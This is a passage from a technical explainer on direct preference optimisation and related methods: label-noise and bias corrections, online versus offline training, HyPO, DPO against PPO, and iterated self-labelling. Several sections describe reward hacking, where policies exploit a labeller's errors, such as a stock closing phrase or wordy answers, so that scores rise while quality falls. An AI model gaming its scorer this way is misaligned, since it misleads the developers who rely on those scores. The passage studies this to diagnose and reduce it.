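The L₋ terms cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves the loss on clean labels. In experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogues, the method was more robust to noisy labels than standard DPO and other noise corrections.

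The developer must know the label-flip rate ε beforehand. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real datasets, but a wrong choice within that range can change the result substantially. Suppose raters truly favour a response 80% of the time, but slips flip 10% of the labels, so the response wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons. A developer who assumes a 20% flip rate would estimate the true preference as (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6, or 90%. At β = 0.1, this error raises DPO's odds multiplier from about a million to 3.5 billion.

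The correction is also right only on average. For a pair with a single label, standard DPO pushes the margin wider with less and less force as the margin grows. The corrected loss with ε = 0.2 keeps pushing however wide the margin gets, because its second term keeps falling in proportion to the margin. Other pairs have to offset this push, so sparse data remain a problem.

This correction makes a systematic error worse. It moves every preference further from 50% because it assumes that random mistakes had pulled the preferences toward 50%. In the example with the hurried raters, assuming ε = 0.2 would turn the labels' 60% preference for the long answer into 66%, and raise the odds multiplier favouring that answer from about 52 to about 840.

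### Correcting for a named bias

Ferrara and colleagues address systematic errors with BA-DPO (bias-adjusted DPO). The developer names an attribute, such as length or the presence of Markdown, and the method adds a bias term to the margin inside the DPO loss:

margin = Δ + θ · (attribute of winner − attribute of loser)

Here Δ is the usual difference in implicit reward, the attribute is 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and θ measures the raters' bias. The policy learns less from a pair when the winner has the favoured feature and the loser lacks it, because θ accounts for part of the win, and learns more when a response wins in spite of the bias.

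For the hurried raters, the labels imply a margin of 0.39 in favour of the long answer. We assumed a bias of θ = 0.8 when setting up the example, so Δ must be −0.41, which is the raters' true preference for the short answer. The policy then gives the short answer far more often, as it would have with honest labels.

In that example we knew θ. Real votes don't show how much of a preference shared by all the raters is bias, so developers have to decide. By default, training starts with θ at zero and the policy at the reference model. In the experiments, the policy ended with roughly the reference model's rate of the feature, which keeps any bias the reference model already has. Alternatively, developers can set a target rate, such as equal use of men's and women's names, and search for the offset that achieves it. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice normative.

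On the dataset with planted biases, BA-DPO kept the share of women's names between 49% and 55%, compared with 96% or 97% under DPO. It kept the share of black-coded names between 55% and 61%, compared with 99% under DPO. Some bias remained because one group of simulated raters leaned the other way on race, which made the single θ fitted to everyone's votes too small. Group-DRO, a rival method that gives extra weight to groups with poor results, removed only 4% to 18% of the shift, because a bias that every group shares produces no disagreement for it to correct.

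With MultiPref's human raters, BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length that DPO had added. It is hard to say whether half is the right amount, because some of the extra length may have been useful. The implicit reward's accuracy is a better sign of the correction's effect. After DPO, the smaller model's implicit reward was 13 percentage points more accurate on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs, and BA-DPO reduced this gap to 2 points or less. In the larger model, the gap fell from 9 points to between 3 and 5.

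BA-DPO corrects only the attributes that developers declare. When Ferrara and colleagues declared just one of the two planted biases, the other stayed in the policy, and BA-DPO only partly removed the one they declared. A program must also be able to measure the attribute from the response. Length is easy to measure, but correcting a preference for confident mistakes would require a program that recognises mistakes, and a developer who had one would have little need for the raters.

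The bias term does not solve the coverage problem, because the loss still constrains only differences between compared responses. In principle, the two kinds of correction could be combined. The bias term sits outside the policy, and Ferrara and colleagues note that it would fit other pairwise losses such as IPO. By the same algebra, it could be added to χPO. A developer who combined them would need to know who wrote the responses, which feature the raters overrate and by how much. To estimate the size of the bias, Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a small set of judgements from raters known to be free of it, which would require new human labels.

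## Whether fresh responses and fresh labels help

χPO, PEPO and the bias-adjusted loss all work with comparisons that already exist. Developers can also collect new ones while the policy trains:

1. The current policy writes two or more responses to a prompt.
2. A labeller picks the better one.
3. A direct loss such as DPO's updates the policy on that pair.
4. The updated policy writes the next responses.

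In online training, this cycle repeats at every update. In iterated training, developers generate thousands of pairs at once, train on all of them, and repeat with the new policy.

A person could label the responses, but people are slow and the loop needs many labels. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, therefore prompt a large language model to choose between the responses. Other researchers use a reward model or the policy's own implicit reward, so an online direct method may still have a separate reward model. As Guo and colleagues point out, a reward model trained on old comparisons brings back part of the original problem, because it has to judge responses unlike those it learned from.

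### What the loop repairs and what it brings back

In the earlier three-response example, a policy that gave the worthless y₃ 98% of the time had the same DPO loss as one that almost never gave it, because nobody had compared y₃ with anything. Labeling pairs sampled from the policy breaks this tie. With probabilities of 1%, 1% and 98%, about 4% of pairs compare y₃ with a better response, and under the Bradley-Terry model the better response wins 73% of those comparisons. Most of the remaining pairs compare y₃ with itself and provide no training signal. At the start of training, when each response is equally likely, 44% of pairs compare y₃ with a better response. Fresh sampling therefore works best early, before the policy has drifted far.

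Labelling new responses during training also lets the policy find errors in the labeller's judgement, which offline training does not search for. Suppose the labeller prefers summaries that end with "Hope this helps!" If an online policy writes the phrase once in a thousand summaries, one of those summaries will soon appear in a pair and usually win. Training then shifts the policy's responses towards the labeller's fixed error, much as in RL with a reward model.

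### Online and offline training at the same KL divergence

The most carefully controlled comparison is in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which followed the design Gao and colleagues used for reward models. A "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled four public datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. One policy, with 770 million parameters, trained offline on these labels with the IPO loss. Another trained online with the same loss, on pairs of its own responses. A separate preference model, with 770 million parameters and fitted to the same golden labels, judged those pairs.

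The golden model also judged the results, comparing each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed baseline, which gives each win rate a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Both online and offline training over-optimised: win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Online training generally did better at the same KL divergence, and its peak was higher on all four datasets, most clearly for summaries and helpfulness. The researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, which should have favoured the offline method.

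This result is surprising because the online policy's labeller learned from the same comparisons that the offline policy was trained on directly, so the online policy received no new information about the golden model's preferences. If imperfect labels were the whole problem, passing them through another imperfect model should not have helped.

Tang and colleagues tested whether better coverage explained the gap between online and offline training. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy offline on them. In their original order, the pairs would reproduce the online run exactly. In random order, they gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on the chat dataset. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, but performance fell sharply when the shuffling went beyond a certain point.

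They conclude from this that coverage alone can't explain the advantage. That is right if coverage means the responses in the dataset as a whole. But the new policy takes its own path through training, and pairs that matched what the online policy was writing at update 3,000 may not match what the new one writes at that stage. The labels then come at the wrong time to correct its mistakes. Coverage of the whole dataset also seemed to matter more for larger policies. As the researchers increased policy size 16-fold, training on shuffled online data came closer to matching online training on two of the three tasks.

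Higher-quality responses did not make up for a lack of fresh ones. Offline training barely improved the starting model even when the dataset came from a policy that had finished online training, whose responses were much better than the originals. Training worked better on pairs that included at least one response from the starting model.

### Why a separate labeller can help on the same data

One possible reason is that judging responses is easier to learn than writing them. The separate preference models reached 70% to 90% accuracy on their training pairs, while the implicit rewards of offline policies peaked at about 70%. Tang and colleagues suggest that a policy has the harder task because it must express a preference through the probabilities of two whole responses. Their preference model also has an advantage over an ordinary reward model because it reads both responses together.

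The separate model, however, became less accurate on the online policy's responses as training went on, which probably explains part of the eventual decline in quality. The online policies wrote better answers than the offline policies, but their accuracy at identifying the preferred response in the original pairs was slightly under 50%.

Fresh responses also help keep the policy close to the reference model. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that offline methods such as DPO need a stronger form of coverage than reward-model RL does. They measure coverage by the largest value of π(y)/π_ref(y) over all responses, whereas Huang and colleagues used an average. DPO is guaranteed to approach the best policy only if this ratio is reasonably bounded for every policy the model could represent. Reward-model RL needs that bound only for policies within some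 KL divergence of the reference model, because it measures the divergence on the policy's own responses and can keep it small. DPO's policy can end up with an infinite KL divergence, even though its loss is derived from an objective with a KL penalty.

The weaker condition is still hard to satisfy. A policy with a KL divergence below 1 from the reference model can give a response 10% of the time even if the reference model would give it only about once in 220,000 times. If the reward model overrates that response, the KL penalty won't prevent the harm. Song and colleagues acknowledge this, and their guarantee assumes that no policy within the permitted divergence raises a response's probability so sharply.

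Their proposed method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), needs fresh responses but no fresh labels. It trains on the original pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on new responses from the policy. In the three-response example, even a tiny penalty would break the tie in favour of the reference model. This would rule out the policy that gives y₃ 98% of the time, but also the one that almost never gives y₃, because neither the data nor the penalty contains any information that y₃ is bad.

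On Reddit summaries, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO, as judged by GPT-4, and a lower KL divergence. It also did better on general chat benchmarks after training on UltraFeedback. Some of the benefit of online training therefore doesn't require a reward model or any new judgement of quality.

### Online DPO with a language model as labeller

Guo and colleagues trained small PaLM 2 models with online and offline versions of DPO. The offline version used existing human labels, and the online version used labels from a much larger PaLM 2 model, prompted to compare each new pair of responses. On Reddit summaries, with Gemini Pro as the judge, offline DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 updates, while online DPO's win rate kept rising over a run of about 12,000 updates.

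People preferred the online version too. Three raters compared the best model from each method, and the online model won 64% of the comparisons on summaries and lost 8%, with ties in the rest. It won 59% and lost 20% on helpfulness, and won 60% and lost 4% on harmlessness. Guo and colleagues report that online training beat offline training about 66% of the time on average across DPO, IPO and SLiC. In a four-way comparison that also included two forms of reward-model RL, raters chose online DPO's summary 58% of the time.

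These are large differences, but the online policy had two advantages: fresh responses and a far larger labeller. Guo and colleagues partly separated them by repeating the online training on summaries with smaller labellers. Gemini Pro again compared the results with offline DPO:

| Labeller for online DPO | Win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|
| Same size as the policy | 36% |
| One size larger | 47% |
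| Much larger | 82% |

When the labeller was the same size as the policy, the online policy lost to the offline one. It still beat its starting model 82% of the time, so the labels were useful, but fresh responses did not make up for the loss of human judgement. Similarly, online DPO with a reward model trained on the old comparisons won less than 30% of the time against online DPO with the large labeller.

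There are also reasons to be cautious about the steady rise in online DPO's win rate. Gemini Pro and PaLM 2 are both Google models and may have similar preferences, so a policy that learned to score well with one might score well with the other. Online DPO also produced noticeably longer responses. Human raters still scored it higher than the other methods among summaries of similar length, so length explains only part of its advantage. But those raters judged only selected checkpoints, so their scores can't show whether quality had begun to fall by the end of the run.

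### DPO against PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that every policy PPO could reach by exactly optimising a reward model fitted to the data also minimises the DPO loss. They add that DPO has other solutions that PPO can't reach. In their example, the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never gives y₃, and the only label prefers y₁ to y₂. A policy that gives y₁ 10% of the time and y₃ 90% of the time minimises the DPO loss, but PPO's KL penalty for that policy would be infinite.

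The example works only because the reference model gives y₃ a probability of exactly zero. If that probability were above zero, the DPO policy would be the best policy for its own implicit reward, and that reward would fit the label as well as any other. A reward model could learn the same reward, and PPO would then lead to the same policy. Ordinary language models give every token some probability, so for them DPO and PPO have the same set of solutions. The practical question is which of these solutions each method tends to find.

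In a test with eight prompts and eight responses, both DPO and the reward model overrated responses missing from the dataset. DPO raised the probability of one of these responses from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's explicit KL penalty kept such responses unlikely, and PPO found the best policy.

Xu and colleagues report that PPO also outperformed DPO in all their language-model experiments, which covered dialogue and programming with models of up to 34 billion parameters. They attribute PPO's poor results elsewhere to its implementation, where they found that large batches, normalised reward signals and a slowly updated reference model mattered most. DPO's early wins over PPO may therefore partly reflect weak implementations of PPO. Weak implementation may also partly explain the low scores for reward-model RL in the four-way comparison by Guo and colleagues. Final scores also don't show how far either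 method over-optimised.

### Whether removing the reward model makes over-optimisation worse

Most of these comparisons change more than the presence of a reward model:

| Comparison | What differs | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues: online against offline IPO | Fresh responses and a separate preference model | Online |
| Guo and colleagues: online against offline DPO | Fresh responses and the source of labels | Online with a large labeller, offline with a small one |
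| Song and colleagues: HyPO against DPO | KL penalty on fresh responses | HyPO |
| Xu and colleagues: PPO against DPO | Fresh responses, a reward model and the training algorithm | PPO |

None of them suggests that removing the reward model reduces over-optimisation. The first is the strongest evidence that an offline direct method produces lower-quality responses at the same KL divergence than a method with a separate scorer. But the offline policy had neither fresh responses nor a separate scorer, so the effect of removing the reward model alone is still unsettled.

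Guo and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the training algorithm. They trained one policy with online DPO and another with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to judge fresh responses. Online DPO did better. This is some evidence that the direct loss doesn't cause the problem, but with only one pair of runs, a difference in tuning could also explain the result.

A fairer test of the reward model would give two methods the same number of labels on fresh responses. One method would train directly on the labels, while the other would use them to update a reward model and then train against that model. The test would need to measure true quality and KL divergence throughout training for both methods.

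### What repeated rounds do with a biased labeller

Fresh labels from the same biased labeller don't correct the bias, and repeated rounds can amplify it. Many iterated methods use each round's finished policy as the reference model for the next. If the labeller's reward r stays the same and there are enough labels to determine it, the optimal policies are

after one round: π₁(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

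after two rounds: π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(2r(y)/β)

and after n rounds the exponent is n · r(y)/β. Ten rounds with β = 0.5 therefore have the same optimum as a single round with β = 0.05. Each round looks cautious, because its penalty applies only to the distance from the last policy, but the total distance keeps growing. If the original model remained the reference throughout, extra rounds would not move the optimum.

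In the earlier example with wrong, good and padded answers, the labels slightly favoured the padded one. With β = 0.5 and a new reference model each round, average quality rises from 0.49 to about 0.90 after three rounds, then falls to 0.44 by the tenth, even though every response is fresh and the supply of labels is unlimited.

Goodhart's law is also easier to identify here than in offline DPO, because the labeller acts as a fixed scorer. The average score it gives the policy's responses rises in every round, while their quality falls in the later rounds.

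Guo and colleagues showed that a policy readily adopts its labeller's preferences. On the helpfulness task, they told the labelling model to prefer answers that were "helpful and very short". The policy's average response shrank from about 120 tokens to about 40, and human ratings of quality fell from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, just above the starting model's 3.19. The researchers asked for brevity deliberately, but a labeller's unnoticed preference would put the same kind of pressure on the policy.

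### When the policy labels its own responses

The loop can also run without an outside labeller. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a model already trained with DPO generates 16 responses to each prompt. Its implicit reward scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses become the winner and loser of a new pair. Another round of DPO then trains the model on these pairs, with its previous version as the reference model.

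The implicit reward strongly favoured long responses. In the first set of new pairs, winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than losers. In UltraFeedback, the dataset originally used to train the model, the average difference was close to zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from human annotators' preference for wordy answers, but that doesn't easily explain so large an increase. Pairing the best and worst of 16 responses probably contributed. If scores follow a normal distribution, the gap between those two is about three times the gap between two random responses, and any length difference that correlates with score grows in proportion. The implicit reward is also a sum over tokens, which tends to favour long responses when the policy itself generated them.

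To correct for this, they subtracted a penalty for each character from the implicit reward before choosing the pairs. A penalty of 0.023 brought the average difference down to −21 characters. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, on pairs chosen with different penalties and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, which reports both an ordinary win rate and one adjusted for length:

| Length penalty | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Average length |
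|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-labelling | 10.7% | 12.7% | |
| None | 15.4% | 13.3% | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 19.3% | 18.9% | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 9.1% | 14.4% | 876 |

Without a length penalty, the ordinary win rate rose by almost five points but the length-adjusted win rate rose by less than one point, so most of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. With the right penalty, both rates rose substantially. Doubling that penalty made the answers very short and lowered the ordinary win rate below its starting value.

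The gains with the correction are still puzzling because nobody supplied new information about quality, but fresh responses are a likely reason for them. Chen and colleagues gave Zephyr two more rounds of DPO on old UltraFeedback pairs, and its length-adjusted win rate rose slightly to 13.4%, then collapsed to 5.0%. Two rounds of the full self-labelling method, which mixes new and old pairs equally, instead raised it to 20.7%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model didn't collapse on the old pairs, but it also gained more from self-labelling.

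The implicit reward also seemed fairly accurate on the model's own responses, agreeing with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4% for a reward model trained on the same original data. This appears to contradict Tang and colleagues' finding that policies ranked their own responses no better than chance. The choice of pairs may explain some of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from the self-labelled dataset, so each pair contained responses that the implicit reward had already scored far apart. Such pairs are easier for the implicit reward to rank than ordinary pairs, and they favour it over the reward model, which was not used to select them.

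Chen and colleagues saw no further gains from self-labelling after three rounds, and they warn that a poorly trained implicit reward can make the process collapse. Their length penalty worked because they knew which bias to look for and could measure it by counting characters. If the implicit reward also favoured confident mistakes, each round would select more of them, and there would be no outside labels to correct this.

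### Whether a cautious start protects later training

Developers often train offline first and online afterwards. In the workshop paper *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that a large β in the offline stage makes the online stage more damaging, although it might seem a sensible precaution. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of β, then used reinforcement learning against a group of three reward models, and measured the true reward by accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their measure of accumulated damage rose with β, from 31 to 43 to 146.

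The evidence is weak. Three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The measure adds up only the periods when the proxy, relative to its starting value, is ahead of true accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues describe this gap as mostly negative, so the total leaves out most of each run. They also made the penalty in the online stage depend on β, so the offline setting wasn't the only thing that changed. They explain the result by saying that a larger β reduces the variety of the policy's responses, but their own proof shows variety increasing with β, and the measured variety was almost the same at all three settings.
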